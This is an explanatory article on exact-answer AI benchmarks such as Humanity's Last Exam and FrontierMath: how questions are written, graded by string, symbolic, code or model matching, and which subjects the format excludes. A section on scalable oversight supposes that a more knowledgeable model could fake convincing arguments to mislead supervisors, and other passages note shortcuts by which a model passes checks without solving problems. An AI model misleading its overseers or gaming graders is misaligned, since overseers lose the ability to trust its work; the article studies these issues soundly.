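# Exact-answer question sets and the subjects they leave out

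## What exact-answer question sets are and why they are used

An exact-answer question set is a collection of test questions for AI systems, each with one short correct answer. The system writes its own answer, and a machine marks it right or wrong by comparing it with the one stored in the answer key. Researchers use these sets to measure what large language models (AI systems that produce text, "models" for short) can do in mathematics, the sciences and other academic subjects. A question set that many laboratories run and report scores on is called a benchmark. Two of the best-known exact-answer benchmarks are Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which spans more than a hundred subjects, and FrontierMath, which contains only mathematics.

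A question is checkable if a machine can decide whether a response agrees with the stored answer, even if the stored answer is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason in physics, reports a close review of 99 HLE questions that found 16 stored answers to be unphysical or incorrect. A machine could still score responses to those 16 questions, but it would mark correct responses wrong.

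### One piece of knowledge in three formats

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, gives an economics problem as a sample HLE item. The problem describes a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms each choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. The price is 120 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 30 to make. The task is to find each firm's output in equilibrium, when neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output.

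In the exact-answer format, the model has to work out how much each firm makes. If its rival makes q units, a firm earns the most by making (90 − q)/2 units. Both firms face the same costs, so in equilibrium they make the same amount. That means q = (90 − q)/2, which gives q = 30. The answer key lists 30, and grading requires no knowledge of economics, only enough flexibility to accept "30 units" as well as "30".

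The same problem can be put in multiple-choice form, with the options 22.5, 30, 45, 60 and 90. The wrong options are all numbers that a half-informed student might produce: 45 is what a single monopolist would make, 22.5 is half of that, 60 is the output of both firms together, and 90 is the output at which the price falls to cost. Grading becomes trivial, since the machine only compares one letter with another. But the model can now find the answer by trying each option in the formula (90 − q)/2 and seeing which one comes back unchanged. Thirty does, while 45 gives 22.5. A model that knows no economics can still guess correctly one time in five.

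An open-ended task on the same market might be to decide whether a competition authority should let the two firms merge, given their claim that merging would cut their unit cost from 30 to 20. The price would rise from 60 to 70, so buyers would lose, but the combined gain to buyers and owners would rise from 3,600 to 3,750 because each unit would cost less to make. An authority that exists to protect buyers would refuse, while one that values profits and buyers' savings equally would approve if it believed the cost claim. Competent economists differ on which standard is right, so neither "yes" nor "no" could serve as the answer key. A grader has to read the whole argument, check the numbers, and decide how well the writer has defended the choice of standard.

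Law, public policy, clinical decisions and philosophy are full of questions like the one about the merger. These are judgment-heavy domains, fields where the quality of an answer depends on weighing considerations on which competent experts may differ. Listing a subject does not show that a benchmark tests this kind of judgment, since its economics questions, for example, could all be duopoly problems.

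### From listed options to written answers

The simplest reason to leave out answer options is that they let people score points by guessing. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25% on average. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field score about 65%, and non-experts with web access about 34%. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Guessing therefore adds the most to the scores of people who know the least. On this simple model, the non-experts' 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and the experts' 65% to knowing about 53%.

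Requiring written answers brings a guesser's score close to zero, but not all the way. A sample question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in the tail of hummingbirds. The answer is presumably a small number, so a few guesses would cover most of the possibilities. This is why *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, which kept only exact-match questions, claims only to have reduced the chance of a lucky answer.

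Answer options also give the model information. As the duopoly example shows, checking a candidate answer is often much easier than finding one. A model can also rule out options that look wrong for reasons unrelated to the subject, and researchers have measured such shortcuts. A multiple-choice score therefore mixes the ability to solve a problem with the ability to recognise a solution, so test builders who want to measure problem solving have good reason to remove the options.

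### Why not go all the way to open-ended tasks?

Essays and full arguments are harder to grade than short answers, though they might seem a better test. Phan and colleagues say multiple-choice and short-answer questions are popular because they are objective and easy to score automatically at scale. Scale Labs, the research arm of one of HLE's makers, likewise describes evaluation on HLE as low-cost because the answers are closed-ended.

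If an expert needed ten minutes to read and mark one open-ended response, marking a test of 2,500 questions would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks, for each model tested. With an answer key, another language model can do the marking instead. *ODSA* (2026), which uses this method on a sample of HLE questions, explains that the job is simple because the judge already has the correct answer and only has to compare it with the tested model's final answer, without solving the problem.

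The second difficulty, which more money would not remove, is that experts can disagree about how to judge an answer. Two careful economists could give the same merger essay different marks because they favour different standards. If model A then beats model B by three points, the difference may be due to who marked the essays. Graders can agree on a marking scheme in advance, but to write it they must take a side on some of the points that experts dispute.

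Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that everyone in the field knows tasks of real-world relevance seldom have short right-or-wrong answers, but that the field has been slow to act on this. The essay recommends using the ways people already judge such work. Its example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. The marking went smoothly, but this was a favourable case because the judges had decades of shared practice in marking proofs. The essay also proposes law review articles and short-story contests, where it is much less clear that the judges would agree.

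Some test builders now include tasks that take more work to grade. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, describes an index that combines nine benchmarks. In the October 2026 version, office tasks get 15%, one of the largest weights, and graders score them partly with rubrics, or lists of criteria. A set of exact-answer questions drawn from HLE gets 10%.

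### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released HLE in 2025. Models were by then scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and the makers wanted a harder test with the same breadth. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. According to Scale AI, the first public version had 2,700 questions, and the number fell to 2,500 after community feedback and the removal of questions that a web search could answer. Of the 2,500, 76% are exact-match and 24% multiple-choice. The makers also keep a private set of questions to detect models that are overfitted to the public ones.

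Scores at launch ran from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, the latter on text-only questions. They were low partly because the makers admitted only questions that the models of the day had failed. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In late August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard with 55.5%. The September table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, both with tools. These figures come from different set-ups, so the gap between 55.5% and 65.0% does not measure one month's progress. Artificial Analysis has moved the full HLE to its list of legacy tests and now uses HLE-Diamond instead, a set of 1,000 questions that all call for written answers.

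FrontierMath, made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on original problems at the level of professional mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* refers to a November 2024 version with 180 problems and a February 2025 version with 290. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the current set dates from 12 June 2026, when an update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and it has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and it gets either one point or none for each problem.

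Progress on FrontierMath has been faster than on HLE. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% on the old Tier 4 for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected set and declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the strongest models. Two of the tier's 43 problems are public, and the score is consistent with 40 correct answers on the other 41. Some caution is warranted because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's comparisons for GPT-5.4 Pro gave opposite results. On Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has all the problems but not all the solutions, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch AI had held back. Neither difference is statistically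 significant.

Epoch AI has since added a test without short answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 unsolved problems for which a model must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The task is open-ended in one sense, because a theorem can have many proofs, but a machine can still grade it, which is possible in few other subjects.

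### Supervision without an answer key

The format of a test also matters for a problem in AI safety. People have to decide when to accept an AI system's work, and this gets harder as the system comes to know more than they do. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that people could not reliably judge unaided. In one such method, a second model criticises the first model's answer, and a person decides whether to accept it.

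Researchers can test such methods with an experiment called sandwiching. They ask non-experts to reach correct answers with the help of a model that knows more than they do. Experts take part only at the end, when researchers use their answers to check whether the model led the non-experts to the correct ones. The experiment gets its name because the model's knowledge falls between that of the two groups. An answer key can replace the experts, which makes exact-answer questions convenient for this work. With the duopoly problem, an experimenter could test hundreds of people without consulting an economist again.

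With the merger, the experimenter would have to go back to the economists, who might disagree. If they were evenly split and the participants ended up in favour of the merger, the model might have misled the participants, or it might have persuaded them of a respectable view that half the profession holds. The experimenter cannot tell which unless someone first decides what counts as being misled.

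Someone who could never have derived the answer of 30 can still put it into the formula and see that it fits. Not every exact answer is that easy to verify, and one from FrontierMath may take a specialist days. But the specialist can settle whether it is right, however well the model argues for it. A supervisor in ordinary life has less help. Bad advice on a merger, for example, can't be exposed this way, because even if prices rise five years later, nobody can observe what would have happened had the authority decided otherwise. The supervisor has to rely on the quality of the argument, which is what a more knowledgeable model is best placed to fake.

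The gap may grow. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicts that the current method of training models by trial and reward will make them superhuman first at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to check. If so, these tasks will provide both the best evidence about what models can do and the easiest experiments on supervising them.

The need for a checkable answer may narrow what these benchmarks test. According to a commentary from the University of Sydney (2026), mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, and the exam reveals almost nothing about work such as writing or project management. This suggests that the format narrows the subjects tested, but does not prove it. Phan and colleagues chose to emphasise mathematics because it tests widely useful reasoning, and they might have done so under any scoring rule. Finding the effect of the format itself requires following a question from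 writing to final score, to see at which steps the subjects with contested answers drop out. Whether their loss matters for oversight depends on whether a method that keeps people from being misled about duopoly outputs would also protect them when the subject is the merger.

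## What a question must be like to have one checkable answer

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as checking whether a response R belongs to A(Q), the set of all correct responses of finite length that a model could write to a question Q. If A(Q) has only one member, a program can store it and compare R with it character by character.

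Hardly any question passes that test literally. A model can write the duopoly answer as "30" or "30 units", and 1/√2 is the same number as √2/2. In practice the condition is slightly looser. All members of A(Q) must mean the same thing, and the grader must be able to recognise this, using either algebra software or a language model. The answer key then needs to store only one member.

"Name a prime number above 1,000" fails this condition because it has infinitely many correct answers, so no single stored answer will do. A machine can still grade the responses by checking each number for divisors. The merger question fails more seriously. Chandak and colleagues assume that a response is either correct or not, which makes A(Q) a definite set, but economists would not agree on which answers to the merger question belong in it.

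### What the condition demands

Someone must know the answer or be able to work it out before the test begins, so that it can go in the answer key. This excludes open research problems, forecasts, and questions about what would have happened if a government had chosen differently.

Some mathematics problems can be checked even when nobody knows the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began with 14 problems that nobody had solved, each with its own checking program in place of a stored answer. One of them asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. A program can quickly check any candidate, but it can't confirm that no such polynomial exists. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Dan Romik, a mathematician on the collection's editorial board, gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Disproving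 it would be a suitable problem for the collection, since one zero in the wrong place would be enough, but proving it would not. Epoch AI's rough guess is that probably between 10% and 40% of the problems it has included have no solution a program could accept.

The answer must also be unique, which is hard to ensure because question writers rely on assumptions they do not notice. Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Two people then judged whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and had only one correct answer. Both approved only 126 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, even though that test covers only natural science. Overall, the filter removed more than half of the questions, and a larger share of those that remained were in science, technology, engineering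 and mathematics, where unique answers were more common.

This is good evidence that requiring a unique answer can by itself shift the mix of subjects, since nobody in this exercise set out to favour mathematics. But it may overstate the effect. The original writers were writing multiple-choice questions, and might have worded them more precisely if they had known the options would be removed. Some questions also needed more expertise to judge than the two annotators had.

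Questions in quantitative subjects can also fail to have a single answer. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems required to have unambiguous constraints and verifiable answers. But specialists who reviewed 56 of its 70 problems for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found errors in 21. The reviewers could not see the official solutions, so the errors were presumably in how the problems were stated. They repaired 19 of them. An ambiguous physics problem usually lacks an assumption, which a specialist can supply without changing what the problem is about. Nobody could repair the merger question this way, because the missing assumption is what is in dispute.

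Short answers are easier to check because a long response can be correct in more ways. A ten-step proof with five ways to word each step has 5¹⁰ versions, nearly ten million, and the theorem may have other proofs. Chandak and colleagues name translation, summarisation, theorem proving and coding as tasks unsuited to comparison with a stored answer. Legal opinions and treatment plans have the same problem.

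Question writers can narrow the range of responses further by prescribing the form of the answer. Under HLE's reviewer instructions, numerical answers should have at most two or three decimals. One of HLE's sample questions, about a three-step chemical reaction, prescribes the notation for each step, including the square brackets. In FrontierMath, the prompt specifies the type of object the model's program must return. The drawback is that the model no longer has to work out what kind of answer the situation calls for. A client who asks a lawyer what to do about a broken contract may need to sue, send a polite letter or drop the matter, and an instruction to "answer with a sum in dollars" would largely make that choice for the lawyer.

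A key also has to stay correct for as long as people use the test. Writers for SimpleQA and BrowseComp, two sets of factual questions, were asked for "single, indisputable, short answers that would not change over time", as Chandak and colleagues report. Much of law and medicine changes, so HLE's reviewers had to make sure that law questions were time-bounded, for instance by adding "as of 2024". The date keeps the key correct, but a lawyer with a client in 2026 needs to know the current law and how a court is likely to read it. One of HLE's own sample questions could still go out of date, because it asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms end in a consonant according to "the latest research" by scholars such as the four it names.

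### Answers that are hard to guess

FrontierMath is stricter than HLE about preventing guessed answers. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), who announced the benchmark for Epoch AI in *FrontierMath*, say that its problems must be "guessproof". Each answer must be an exact whole number or a mathematical object, such as a matrix or a symbolic expression, that a script can verify. It must also be so large or complicated that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics. Reviewers check each problem for this and look for shortcuts and patterns that would give the answer away.

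A guesser choosing among N equally plausible answers has a 1/N chance of being right, so keeping that chance below 1% requires more than 100 plausible answers. Yes-or-no questions have far fewer, as do most questions that ask for a small count or a choice among a few categories. HLE's question about hummingbird tendons probably has too few as well.

In subjects without numbers, it is especially difficult to write questions whose answers are both short and hard to guess. A nine-digit whole number is short and has 900 million possible values. The central questions of law and medicine mostly have few plausible short answers. A defendant is either liable or not, and a patient has one of a handful of plausible diseases. A question writer can make guessing harder by asking for reasons, but then the answer is no longer short and A(Q) contains many responses that differ in substance.

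History and literature questions can have one checkable answer if they ask for precise facts such as names, dates and technical terms, which are short and hard to guess. Phan and colleagues list precise historical details, trivia and local customs among the highly specific topics that HLE questions may cover. A historian can supply many such facts without having to weigh two explanations of the same war.

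### The rules of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues made most of these requirements written rules for HLE. They prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, and required specific answers that experts in the field would accept. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored each submission from 0 to 5, where 0 meant the question should be discarded.

The instructions tell reviewers to give 0 to questions of the form "Give a proof of", "Explain why" and "Provide a theory that explains". They describe such questions as "usually bad" because the organisers have no proper way to evaluate the responses. The rule therefore reflects a limit of the grading rather than the value of proofs or explanations. It applies to mathematics as well as history, though a mathematician can often ask for a number instead.

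Questions about morality or what is ethical also score 0. The instructions give no reason for this rule and do not qualify it with "usually". Such questions would do badly even without the rule, because those that moral philosophers disagree on have no single answer, and those that everyone agrees on are likely to be too easy for an exam of this kind. Still, the rule explicitly excludes a whole subject, while the same instructions allow a handful of questions about films and television.

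Philosophy remains eligible. According to the instructions, reviewers of questions in philosophy, psychology and similar fields usually check whether the author's explanation refers to a book, a paper or a standard theory. This gives reviewers something to check the answer against, but it also limits what authors can ask. "Can it ever be right to lie to a friend?" would score 0. A question about how Kant replies to an objection in a particular essay could pass, because there is a text to consult. A model could answer the Kant question perfectly by knowing what he wrote, without being good at judging whether he was right.

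In the second round of review, HLE's organisers told reviewers to apply the standard of graduate-level difficulty less strictly to questions outside science, as long as they were challenging and interesting. This suggests that the organisers didn't simply want a science test. But they still required humanities questions to have closed answers.

Reviewers could enforce the form of a question better than they could check whether its answer was correct. A review took three to five minutes on average, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five. They could see that a question asked for a number, but they rarely had time to establish which number was correct.

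### Turning a proof into a number

Test authors often start with a problem that breaks one of these rules and rewrite it to comply. *CHAMP* (2024), a set of 270 competition-level mathematics problems, contains many such rewrites in number theory, where most problems require proofs. In one original problem, the task is to prove that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime for a whole number n greater than 1. In the rewritten version, the task is to find how many n from 1 to 99 make the expression prime, and the stored answer is 1.

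A proof of the original can run as follows. If n is even, both terms are even, so the sum is an even number larger than 2 and cannot be prime. If n is odd, write n = 2k + 1 and let b = 2ᵏ. Then 4ⁿ equals 4b⁴, and the sum splits into two factors:

n⁴ + 4b⁴ = (n² + 2nb + 2b²)(n² − 2nb + 2b²)

The smaller factor equals (n − b)² + b². When n is 3 or more, b is at least 2, so this factor is at least 4 and the sum is not prime. For example, when n = 3, the sum is 145, which is 29 × 5. The stored answer comes from the only remaining case, n = 1, where b = 1, the smaller factor is 1, and the sum is the prime number 5.

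A model can reach the same answer without any of this. It can test all 99 numbers in a moment with a computer, because the largest has only 60 digits. If it has no computer, it can work out the first four values, 5, 32, 145 and 512, and guess that none of the rest is prime.

The conversion therefore drops the factorisation, which is the one real idea in the problem, and reduces a claim about all whole numbers to 99 cases. It also drops any check on the model's reasoning, and *CHAMP* warns that wrong reasoning can lead to a right final answer. The new question would fail FrontierMath's standard too, since anyone who suspects a trick will try 0 or 1. In return, the model has to discover that the primes stop after the first case, which the original gave away.

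In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that their converted problems preserve the core mathematical reasoning of the originals. They convert a problem such as "prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b" into one that asks for the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b, which is 2.

A problem that asks for a proof of a + b ≥ 2√(ab) can be changed to ask for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all non-negative a and b. A complete solution still includes the proof. Setting a = b = 1 shows that C cannot be more than 2, and expanding (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 shows that 2 always works. But a model that only tries a = b = 1 can give the right answer without proving the inequality, which was all the original problem asked for. Sheng and colleagues guard against this by checking the steps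 of each solution as well as its final answer.

### Turning a clinical decision into a number

An invented medical case shows the effect of applying HLE's rules to a question of judgment. An 82-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots in the heart and lead to a stroke. She also has high blood pressure and diabetes. She has fallen three times this year, had a bleeding ulcer two years ago, lives alone and dislikes taking tablets. Should her doctor recommend an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely and bleeding more dangerous?

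Good doctors could disagree, so the question does not yet have a single answer. The author needs to base it on a published standard, such as the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation. The score gives two points for an age of 75 or more, and one each for being female, for high blood pressure and for diabetes. Heart failure, an earlier stroke and disease of the blood vessels would add points, so the author has to state that the patient has had none of these. A newer version of the score leaves out the point for being female, so the author also has to name the version. The finished question gives her age, sex and medical history, asks for her CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, and ends with "Answer with a whole number". The answer is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5.

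The new version leaves out the facts that the patient falls, has an ulcer, lives alone and dislikes tablets, because none of them affects the score. It also no longer requires weighing a possible stroke against a possible bleed, or deciding how much the patient's own wishes should count. The doctor in the original case had to notice which facts mattered and might have asked for more, such as why she keeps falling. The new version states every fact that matters and doesn't call for a recommendation that must be defended and explained to someone.

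Anyone who can prove the theorem about n⁴ + 4ⁿ can also give the count, so a model that gets the count wrong cannot prove the theorem, unless it just made a slip. Poor results on converted proof problems are therefore good evidence that a model is bad at proving, while good results are weaker evidence that it is good at it. The clinical score is not tied to the decision about the drug in this way. Two doctors who disagree about the drug will both answer 5, and a doctor who adds up the points wrongly may still give the patient sound advice. Poor results on converted clinical problems may therefore show only that the model does not know the points system.

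The question writer could stay closer to the decision by asking whether a named guideline recommends the drug for this patient. But a random guess at a yes-or-no answer would be right half the time, and the correct answer would reflect what the guideline's writers decided about patients in general.

### Multiple choice as a fallback

Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, acknowledge that frontier research is so complex that it is difficult to write verifiably closed-ended questions about it. Researchers therefore sometimes fall back on multiple choice and ask for the most plausible of the listed options. The organisers had to explain this to the expert reviewers so that they would compare the options with one another rather than look for a perfect answer.

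The fallback weakens the condition on A(Q). One of five or more options must be better than the others, but the correct responses no longer have to form a single class among everything a model could write. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, an author might list a full dose of the anticoagulant, a reduced dose, aspirin, an operation to close off the part of the heart where clots form, and no treatment. The doctors would only have to agree on which of these five is best, not on an ideal plan.

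If they disagree even about that, the author can make the patient's last bleed more recent and more severe until one option stands out, or replace the closest competitor with something clearly worse. Both changes make the keyed answer safer by making a close decision easier. The question still has no option for a doctor who would first find out why the patient keeps falling and decide about the drug next month.

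Multiple choice lets Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) include some questions that would not work as exact-answer questions. FrontierMath does not use multiple choice, and neither does HLE-Diamond, which requires written answers throughout. Deleting the options does not turn these into exact-answer questions, because a question like "which of these is most plausible?" cannot be answered without them.

The number of HLE questions that depend on the fallback is hard to estimate. One published sample is a multiple-choice question that asks for which of five classes of graphs a certain random process behaves well. Its answer follows from a proof, so no expert has to judge which option is most plausible. The 24% of HLE that is multiple-choice must therefore include questions with definite answers, and the share that depends on the fallback is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

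## How a machine checks a written answer

A grader compares a model's response with the stored answer and marks it right or wrong. The simplest graders check whether the characters match. More capable ones recognise different ways of writing the same answer, which matters most outside mathematics because few other subjects have a fixed notation. A benchmark whose grader only matches characters has to avoid questions that people answer in their own words.

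### Comparing strings

String comparison checks whether two sequences of characters, called strings, are identical. The program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the answer key, usually ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. In the duopoly problem, a response of "30" earns the point, but "thirty" and "30 units" do not, though both are correct. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the chemistry example of "NaCl" and "sodium chloride", which name the same substance but do not match as strings.

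A match is therefore strong evidence that the response agrees with the key, but a mismatch is only weak evidence of disagreement. Phan and colleagues warned HLE's reviewers that the automatic check sometimes missed correct answers to exact-match questions, and asked them to confirm that the models had failed. Any exact-match question that a model had answered correctly had to be removed, so an unnoticed grading mistake could let an easy question into the exam.

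### Comparing mathematical expressions

Mathematics has rules for deciding when two expressions are equal, and a program can apply them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, makes a free grader of this kind called *Math-Verify*. It first searches the response for an answer, trying specific patterns, such as a number in a box, before vaguer ones. It then strips units, repairs small errors of notation, and converts the text into an expression that algebra software can handle. Finally, it compares this expression with the answer key. If the two are not identical as text, it checks whether they have the same structure (as a + b and b + a do), whether their numerical values agree to a set precision, and whether their difference simplifies to zero.

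In the documentation's example, the answer key is {1,3} ∪ {2,4}, the union of two sets. A response of {1,2,3,4} passes because the software computes the union and gets the same four elements. The same method shows that 1/√2 equals √2/2.

Some correct answers still fail. Suppose the task is to solve 3 < 2x + 1 < 5 and the answer key stores the solution as the interval (1, 2). A model that writes "1 < x < 2" is correct, but Math-Verify marks it wrong by default. Hugging Face chose this rule because a model could otherwise copy the inequality from the question and leave the software to solve it. A grader that recognises more equivalent forms also gives a model more ways to pass without solving the problem.

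The choice of grader can change scores a great deal. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the effect of replacing the grader on a public ranking of models. The company regraded 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems from MATH, a collection of school and university mathematics. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The old grader required a fixed closing sentence, so it found no answer in a response that ended by saying someone has 5 cars, with the 5 in a box. DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in boxes, and their scores almost tripled.

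The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93). Hugging Face attributes this to the many problems in these subjects whose answers are sets or matrices, which the old grader handled badly. The old grader had therefore made models look worse at algebra than they were. Since grading errors affected some branches of mathematics more than others, they may also partly explain low scores in subjects with wordier answers.

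### Running submitted code

FrontierMath avoids most notation problems by having the model submit a program. According to Epoch AI, the program must be a Python function called answer() that takes no inputs and finishes within 30 seconds on ordinary hardware. The prompt also instructs the model to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the rule for awarding the point mentions only the answer.

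Suppose the answer to a problem is the number of ways to choose 100 objects from 200. This number has 59 digits, and a model could easily miscopy one. The function only has to return math.comb(200, 100), and Python works out the digits.

A function that lists every possible selection and counts them would define the same number, but it would not finish within the 30-second limit, or even within the lifetime of the universe, so it would get no credit. Failing it seems reasonable, since the model would have restated the problem without solving it. But a method that needs 40 seconds would also fail, even if its mathematics were correct.

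When answers are written as Python code, a benchmark can include questions whose answers are too long or intricate to write out reliably. The answer still has to be something Python can represent, such as a number, a matrix or a polynomial. The format therefore widens the range of possible questions in mathematics but adds few in history or law.

### Answer matching by a language model

A language model can check whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. For a question about which settlement ended the Thirty Years' War, the answer key might contain "the Peace of Westphalia", while a model might answer "the treaties signed at Münster and Osnabrück in 1648". String comparison would reject that answer and algebra software would be no use, but a language model with a little historical information can recognize that both refer to the same settlement.

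HLE uses this method, called answer matching, for its published scores. Phan and colleagues use OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader and give it the question, the full response and the stored answer. They instruct it to extract the final answer, or write "None" if there isn't one, and then explain whether that answer differs meaningfully from the stored one. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for any other answer. It returns "yes" if the two match, or if a numerical answer is within a small margin of error, and "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity.

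The instructions include a worked example. The key is cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))), and the response is cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). The grader can use two identities:

cot(π/n) = cos(π/n) / sin(π/n)

cot(π/2n) = (1 + cos(π/n)) / sin(π/n)

When it divides the first by twice the second, the sines cancel and the stored expression remains, so the answer is "yes". Matching can therefore require some knowledge of the subject, though much less than solving the problem does.

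One weakness is that the instructions do not define a "small margin of error". If the key for the duopoly problem is 30, it is unclear whether 30.1 should pass. Chandak and colleagues gave their human graders a limit of 1%, which would admit 30.1 and exclude 31. HLE's grader has to choose its own limit, and another model might choose a different one. HLE used two models as graders, GPT-4o to check responses when authors submitted their questions and o3-mini to mark the final exam.

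Test builders often combine the methods. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models, a program first compares mathematical answers symbolically, and a language model is used only when the answer key is a description in words. For questions that require a search, the language model checks only the answers that failed an exact match, so it can accept a correct answer phrased in an unexpected way but can't overrule an exact match.

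### What the options give away

Answer matching makes it practical to drop the options from multiple-choice tests. To measure how much those options reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions kept out of training. It was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and offers two options per question, so guessing would give 50%. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, and 39% on the older MMLU, where chance is 25%.

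Some of the clues are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, the correct option is "0" and the other nine all carry the unit J/K. In a biology question, the correct option is a much longer list than any other. MMLU-Pro's makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make such shortcuts more common. Correcting a test doesn't reliably remove them. The classifier scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, its corrected version.

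These figures show that the options contain clues, but not how much those clues inflate ordinary scores, because a model that sees the question may never use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the options.

### Agreement with the true grade

To find out which format gives the most accurate marks, Chandak and colleagues took one model's responses to the hardest problems in MATH and treated Math-Verify's marks as the true grades. They counted how often other ways of marking agreed with those grades. A simple percentage would be misleading, because if 70% of the responses are correct, a grader can reach 70% agreement by marking everything correct.

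They therefore used Scott's π, which measures how far two sets of marks agree beyond what chance would produce:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of responses on which the two agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If one marks a share p of the responses correct and the other a share q, and m is the average of p and q, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². For the grader that accepts everything, p is 0.7 and q is 1, so m is 0.85 and Pₑ is 0.745. Perfect agreement gives a π of 1, but this grader's π is (0.70 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about −0.18, which is worse than chance.

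| How the response was marked | Grader has the key? | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without a key | No | 0.72 |
| Options shown one at a time, each to be called true or false | Yes | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | Yes | 0.26 |
| Option to which the model gives the highest probability | Yes | 0.07 |

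If both sets of marks accept half of the responses, a π of 0.97 means that they agree on 98.5% of them, 0.72 means 86%, and 0.26 means 63%. The last conversion is rougher because multiple choice accepted more than half. Of the errors multiple choice made, 85% were false positives, in which the model picked the correct option but could not produce the answer unaided.

The table's two results for DeepSeek v3 differ only in whether it had the key. With the key, Qwen3 did far better than DeepSeek v3 did without it, even though Qwen3 has about 400 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A model judge with the key only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, while one without it has to decide whether a response is correct, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern on questions answered in words, where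 over 80% of the errors made by strong judges without a key came from accepting wrong responses. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) also reports that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

An overall score can be nearly right even when many of the individual marks are wrong. Showing options one at a time put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the method's π was only 0.43.

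The near-perfect figures measure agreement with Math-Verify, which supplied the reference grades by comparing responses with the same answer key that the matchers had. An error in the key would have led both to the same wrong grade, so it would not have lowered their agreement.

### What the format costs in coverage

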